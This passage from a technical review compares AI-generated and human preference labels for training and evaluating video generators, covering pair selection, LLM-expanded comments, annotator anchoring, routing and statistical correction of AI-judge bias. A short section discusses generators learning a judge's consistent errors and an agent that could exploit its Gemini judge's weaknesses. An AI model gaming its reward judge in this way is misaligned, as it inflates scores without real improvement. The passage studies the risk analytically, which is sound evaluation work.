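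### When a generator learns the labeller's errors

Random mistakes partly cancel out over thousands of labels, but the generator learns the mistakes that a labeller makes consistently. VisionReward, for example, tends to score frozen copies higher than moving clips, so a generator trained to raise that score could learn to reduce movement, even if viewers prefer the movement.

Xu, Wang and colleagues observed a similar problem when they trained a generator on visual puzzles using scores from a VLM, Qwen3.6-27B. After about 400 to 500 training steps, the generator's results temporarily got worse. The objects still moved mostly as they should, but the white backgrounds had turned grey, and the VLM's scores didn't penalise this enough to prevent it.

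Training on the VLM's scores still seems to have helped overall. The generator scored 0.470 before this training and 0.497 after it, although the two runs used different generation settings. Training with the rule-based program instead gave 0.522, with the same settings as the 0.497. The program had an advantage because it also scored the final clips. Such a program can also only be written for tasks with a defined solution, and no simple rule could decide which beach clip people would like better.

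Using the same AI judge for training and testing can hide the judge's errors. Li and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores both to train their agent and to measure its progress. If the agent had learned to exploit a weakness in Gemini's judgement, its test score would still have risen.

Their human evaluation partly addresses this concern. Raters preferred the agent's clips to those of the same generator without the agent in 88% of judgements, but this comparison doesn't show how much Gemini's scores contributed to the improvement. Leaving those scores out of training lowered the agent's result from 75.6 to 73.3, but that result also came from Gemini. Having people compare clips from the versions trained with and without Gemini's scores would show whether viewers notice the difference.

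### The case for AI labels

The realistic alternative to an AI label is often one quick answer from a paid annotator. On pairs where two people agree 70% of the time, one annotator would match the majority of five others 79% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 87.7% in *Loupe*. Those pairs may have been easier, but the result gives reason to doubt that a single human label is better.

AI models can also label data on a scale that would be difficult with people. Wu, Kag and colleagues had o3 label all 55,000 of their pairs second by second, while their human annotators labelled 10,000. Each AI label was less useful, but the generator trained on them was almost as good as the one trained on human labels. Using 5.5 times as many labels may still cost less if an AI label costs a small fraction of a human one and the clips already exist.

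AI labels are also easier to revise. If a team finds that it left movement out of its guidelines, it can change the instructions and have the model label every pair again. With human annotators, it would have to retrain them and pay for the whole collection a second time. Using a model also avoids the fatigue that annotators feel after several hundred clips, and spares people from watching violent or disturbing videos.

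Human labels also have systematic errors, such as favouring clips with little movement. In the study by Wu, Kag and colleagues, training on ordinary human labels reduced movement to 0.535, compared with 0.672 for o3's segment labels. This shows that human labels can damage a generator more than carefully collected AI labels, but not that o3 judges movement better than people, because the pairs and the labelling method also differed.

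### The case for human labels

An AI label is a prediction of the preference that a human label records, so if the two differ on a matter of taste, the AI label is wrong by definition. Every test described above needed human judgements to check the AI labels. A good result applies only to the kinds of clips tested, so when a new generator makes unfamiliar mistakes, researchers can't know whether the AI labeller detects them until people have checked the clips.

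AI labellers are also least reliable on clips from strong generators, where better labels would help most. These clips tend to be close in quality, and their remaining faults are often brief or involve movement. A labeller with an average match rate of 90% can still do poorly on them. Collecting more labels from the same model doesn't solve this, because it will probably make the same mistake each time, whereas different people may notice different things.

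Human labels can also show how much people disagree. A single AI labeller that gives one answer per pair hides lasting differences in taste, such as those Tam and colleagues found between their annotators. If many developers used the same labelling model, their generators could drift towards the same look, even if large groups of viewers preferred something else.

Human labels also worked better for training. A generator trained on 20,000 human-labelled pairs was better than one trained on 55,000 pairs labelled by o3. If a developer also has to pay for new clips, needing more of them can cancel out much of the saving from AI labels. Newer models may narrow the gap, but measuring by how much will require new human votes.

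## Dividing the labelling between people and AI models

A team can use AI models to choose the pairs that people watch, to expand or draft people's answers, or to label the easier items. It can also label everything with AI and use a small human sample to correct the result. All of these methods save annotators' time, but some let a model's mistakes into data that looks like human judgement.

### Choosing which pairs people see

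Zhang and colleagues wanted to rank five generators without having every annotator watch all 2,000 pairs. Their evaluation protocol, T2VHE, selects pairs in five steps:

1. Software adds up seven automatic measures, including flicker, smoothness and amount of movement, to give each clip one score.
2. Prompts whose clips have similar scores go to the front of the queue.
3. Annotators label the first 200 pairs. The Rao and Kupper model turns their votes into a strength for each generator on each of the six questions.
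4. The other pairs come in batches of 80. The software drops some of them at random, and is more likely to drop a pair if one generator is much stronger than the other.
5. The software updates the strengths as votes come in. Labelling stops when the ranking on every question has stayed the same for several rounds.

The paper seems to describe step 4 backwards. It says the probability of dropping a pair falls as the gap in strength between the two generators grows, which would drop the closest pairs most often. But about three quarters of the dropped pairs involved Gen2, by far the strongest generator.

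Annotators labelled 1,068 pairs on average, and the ranking matched the one from all 2,000. Gen2's score had a wide confidence interval because people had compared it with the others less often. Even the lower end of that interval was above every other generator's score, so Gen2's first place was secure, but the size of its lead was uncertain. The procedure is therefore better suited to finding the best generator than to measuring its lead.

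The automatic scores also affect which subjects people see first. Food and architecture prompts were common among the first 200 pairs, while vehicles, scenery and animals were rarer. Anyone who trains on these labels gets a different mix of subjects than the original prompts had, and fewer pairs with a clear winner.

*RAVEN-Eval* (2026) uses a similar method but first gives every generator some comparisons. It then favours pairs of generators with close or uncertain scores, adds a bonus for those with few comparisons, and checks after every 10 pairs whether it can stop. *K-Sort Arena* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) has voters rank more than two clips at a time. In a simulation with 50 generators, its ranking settled 16.3 times faster than Elo with random pairs. Real voters would save less time than this, because ranking several clips takes longer than comparing two.

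### Short comments that a language model expands

A reward model that explains its scores needs written explanations to learn from, and these take annotators much longer to write than scores. For *VideoScore2*, annotators wrote only short comments next to their scores, such as "Low resolution, brightness is unstable". Claude 4 Sonnet then received the comments and some frames from the clip, but not the human scores. It wrote an assessment, usually of 200 to 600 words, and gave its own scores.

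Most of the detail in these assessments must come from Claude, since a five-word comment can't support 400 words of analysis. Claude worked from still frames, so it may have missed or invented faults in movement. Claude was also told not to mention the comments, so readers can't easily separate what a person noticed from what Claude added. When an assessment didn't fit the final score, GPT-5-mini changed the wording to match, for example from "slight blur" to "noticeable blur", and nobody checked the clip again.

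The researchers tested whether the explanations helped by training one model with them and another without. The table shows the results after the first stage of training, where higher is better.

| Test | Task | With explanations | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| *VideoScore2*'s own test | Score one clip | 39.8 | 32.2 |
| MJ-Bench-Video | Score one clip | 66.9 | 59.1 |
| VideoPhy2 | Score one clip | 30.0 | 21.8 |
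| VideoGen-RewardBench | Compare two clips | 50.8 | 54.7 |
| T2VQA-DB | Compare two clips | 52.4 | 58.6 |

Explanations improved scoring but made comparisons worse, so they may not be worth adding if a reward model only has to pick winners.

### Checking human scores against a model's

Claude's scores also served as a check on the annotators' scores. The researchers report the differences for 4,951 videos, each with three scores.

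| Difference | Scores | Share | What the researchers did |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,710 | 31.7% | Kept the human score |
| 1 point | 7,698 | 51.8% | Kept the human score |
| 2 points | 2,062 | 13.9% | Averaged the two |
| 3 or more | 383 | 2.6% | Had the whole video scored again, up to three times |

The largest differences affected 337 videos, or 6.8%. The researchers call this check "human inspection" in a caption, but the procedure they describe in the text does not have anyone rewatch these videos. They refer to the repeated scoring as resampling, so Claude probably produced the new scores. They then discarded fewer than 10% of entries.

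Averaging moved about one score in seven a point closer to Claude's. If an annotator gave a clip 2 and Claude gave it 4, the dataset records 3. Discarding entries may also have removed videos in which people notice something that Claude misses. The researchers set aside their 500 test videos after this processing, so the test probably includes some averaged scores, which could slightly favour models that score clips as Claude does.

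### Whether suggestions pull annotators towards them

Annotators can save time by correcting a model's labels instead of starting from scratch. In *X-World 1.6* (2026), a paper on generating virtual cities, five annotators took two days to label 150 generated videos from scratch and one day to correct a vision-language model's labels. If they labelled the same videos both times, some of the saving may come from already knowing them. People can also work faster because they accept suggestions without checking them carefully.

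The best evidence on how AI suggestions affect annotators comes from text. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), 410 people marked the themes in excerpts from community conversations, with five people reading each excerpt. Without suggestions, 40% of GPT-4's labels matched the choices of at least three of the five. When people saw GPT-4's labels, this rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the screen displayed them. Telling people that the suggestions came from AI did not remove the effect. When the suggested labels were already highlighted, 38% matched the choices of all five people, compared with 8% without suggestions.

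The suggestions didn't save time. People spent 54 seconds on an excerpt without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's, partly because they also had to rate how helpful these were. GPT-4 also appeared far more accurate when the researchers compared its answers with labels from people who had seen them. Its F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect match, rose from 0.47 to 0.79.

AI suggestions can influence experts too. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), expert annotators' average match with a language model rose from 43.9% to 71.5% when they saw its suggestions.

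Other studies found a weaker effect. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), students corrected many of the wrong suggestions. *Analysis of Automatic Annotation Suggestions for Hard Discourse-Level Tasks in Expert Domains* (2019) found that suggestions brought experts' labels closer to the model's, but experts who saw suggestions still agreed with those who didn't as often as two experts without suggestions agreed with each other. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators checked a model's labels for the emotions in short texts. When the researchers hid these labels, agreement fell only slightly, and the work took about 50% longer.

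Showing annotators a model's suggestions can inflate agreement, even if they accept only some of them without checking. Suppose two annotators who judge for themselves agree with each other, and with the model, on 60% of pairs. If each instead accepts the model's suggestion without checking on a random half of the pairs, both will do so on a quarter of the pairs and always agree there. They still agree on 60% of the rest, so total agreement rises to 70%. If both answers are equally common, kappa doubles from 0.2 to 0.4, even though neither annotator judges clips any better.

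Researchers can measure how much AI suggestions influence annotators by hiding the suggestions on a random sample of pairs and comparing the answers. They can also include some deliberately wrong suggestions to see how often annotators correct them. Agreement figures should come only from pairs labelled without suggestions.

Annotators may be influenced less by an AI model's evidence than by its verdict. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people check facts in AI-written sentences with help from an AI model that was often wrong on those sentences. When people saw the model's verdict and reasoning, they did worse than unaided people on the sentences it had misjudged. When they saw only its search results and quotations from sources, they did better than unaided people where the model was right (79.3% against 71.3%) and no worse where it was wrong. But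 once the annotators had gained experience, the evidence no longer helped, and showing them everything, including the verdict and the model's confidence, reduced their accuracy.

A similar tool for video might mark the moments when two clips differ most without suggesting which is better. The annotator would be less likely to miss a leg that vanishes for a few frames, but would still decide how much it matters. The marks could influence that decision, because people may judge a fault more harshly when software has marked it.

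### Sending each item to a person or a model

Routing sends an item to a person only when the person is likely to do enough better than the model to justify the cost. If a share $s$ of items goes to people, who are right on a share $h$ of them where the model would have been right on a share $a$, total accuracy rises by

$$s(h-a)$$

Jain and colleagues used the model's confidence to decide which sentences people should label. They ran the model 50 times on each of 1,918 sentences and took its most common answer. If 62% or fewer of the valid runs gave that answer, they sent the sentence to people, which happened for 280 sentences (14.6%). On these, the majority vote of several people was right 71.3% of the time and the model 60.5%, so using the people's labels raised accuracy across all the sentences from 87.7% to 89.3%. People judging all the sentences reached only 80.6%. The researchers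 chose the threshold, one of the best, using the same sentences they tested on, so the gain may be slightly smaller on new ones.

Routing the items a model is unsure about to people works only if the model is less confident when it is wrong. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested routing on questions about general knowledge, long documents and deception. Accuracy rose only from 68.9% to 69.3%, because the model was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. People were right where the model was wrong on 8.9% of items, so perfect routing could have reached almost 78%.

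For video, a simple sign of low confidence is that the model changes its choice when the clips swap places. Another is disagreement between models. *iWorld-Bench* (2026) had three VLMs check 330,000 descriptions of videos and sent the 18.6% on which they disagreed to people. People also checked 10,000 descriptions that all three models had accepted, because disagreement can't reveal mistakes that the models share. These labels describe what a video contains, though, not which of two clips is better.

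Preferences are harder to route because the pairs that are hard for a model to judge may also divide people, as clean clips divided Tam and colleagues' annotators. If a model sends such a pair to one annotator, a second would often answer differently. Routing should help more with brief faults, which a careful person can find and a model may miss.

Most work on dividing preference labels this way also uses text. In *RLTHF* (2025), people labelled a targeted 6–7% of pairs, and a reward model trained on a mixture of human and AI labels then relabelled the whole dataset. A language model trained on the result did better than one trained entirely on human labels, perhaps because the reward model smoothed out individual people's mistakes. Targeting the pairs also worked better than choosing the same number at random. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), AI models labelling a new pair are shown similar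 pairs that people have already judged. Doing this for video would make each label more expensive, because the models would have to process several extra clips with every pair.

### Correcting AI labels with a human sample

A team can estimate how often one generator beats another even if some of the AI labels are wrong. An AI model labels all the pairs, people label a random sample of them, and the team uses the average difference between the two sets of labels on that sample to correct the AI model's overall estimate. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference.

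Suppose AI labels give generator A 62% of wins on 10,000 pairs. On another 500 pairs from the same source, the AI labels give A 61% and people give it 55%. The AI labels therefore favour A by 6 points, and the corrected estimate is 62 − 6 = 56%. In general,

$$\hat{p} = \bar{h}_n + \lambda(\bar{a}_N - \bar{a}_n)$$

Here $\bar{h}_n$ is people's result on the $n$ shared pairs, and $\bar{a}_n$ and $\bar{a}_N$ are the AI results on those pairs and on the $N$ others. The weight $\lambda$ controls how much the AI labels count. With $\lambda = 1$, the estimate is 55 + (62 − 61) = 56%. The 95% margin of error is then

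$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\bar{a}_N(1-\bar{a}_N)}{N} + \frac{d-(\bar{a}_n-\bar{h}_n)^2}{n}}$$

where $d$ is the share of the 500 pairs on which the AI label and the human label differ. If they differ on 20%, the margin is ±4.0 points, so the result is 56%, with a range of 52% to 60%. The 500 human labels alone would give 55% ± 4.4. The AI labels alone would give 62% ± 1.0, which looks very precise but doesn't include the corrected estimate.

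The correction removes the bias but may add little precision. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes a refinement that calculates the weight $\lambda$ from the data. The weight is near 1 if the AI labels are accurate and near 0 if they add nothing. The table applies this to the example. Its last column shows how many human labels would be needed, without any AI labels, to match the margin of error at the best weight.

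| AI matches people | Margin with $\lambda$ = 1 | Best $\lambda$ | Estimate | Margin | Worth in human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | ±4.9 | 0.38 | 55.4% | ±4.0 | 580 |
| 80% | ±4.0 | 0.58 | 55.6% | ±3.5 | 760 |
| 90% | ±2.9 | 0.78 | 55.8% | ±2.7 | 1,290 |

At a 70% match rate, giving the 10,000 AI labels full weight makes the estimate less precise than using the 500 human labels alone. With the best weight, the AI labels improve precision only as much as about 80 more human labels would.

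The gain can be even smaller on real data. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 matched 68.34% of human votes on pairs of texts, but its labels had a correlation of only 0.18 with the votes. At that correlation, AI labels would make the 500 human labels in the example worth about 516.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) uses human votes from Chatbot Arena to compare ways of making the correction. One method estimates how often the AI judge is right when people prefer A and when they prefer B, then uses those rates to calculate the true share who prefer A. If the AI matches people on 80% of pairs, this gives 56.7% in the example. Another method estimates how often people prefer A when the AI picks A and when it picks B, which gives 55.6%. The two results differ by much less than the margin of error.

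*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* cites evidence that correcting an AI judge's bias with very few human labels can do worse than using those labels alone, and sets a minimum of 15. Even with 15, the margin of error on a win rate would be wide. The human-labelled clips also have to be of the same kinds as those the AI judge labels, because its bias may change with a new generator or with longer videos.

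The correction also doesn't identify which of the 10,000 AI labels are wrong. It can make a reported win rate more accurate, but a generator trained on the same labels with DPO will still learn from all the errors.

Choosing pairs according to earlier votes, as Zhang and colleagues do, makes the correction harder because the human sample is no longer random. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) solves this by dividing each vote's contribution by the probability of choosing that pair of models. A vote on a pair with a 10% chance of being chosen counts five times as much as a vote on a pair with a 50% chance. Without this step, frequently shown pairs have too much influence, and if preferences don't fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly, the ranking can be wrong however many votes people cast.

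Sargent and colleagues' method also gives the AI judge a separate weight for each pair of models, so the judge can count for more where it predicts people's votes well. In simulations, the method cut evaluation costs by up to 53% without losing precision. But they prove that unless the judge is perfect, some of the comparisons people see must still be chosen at random.
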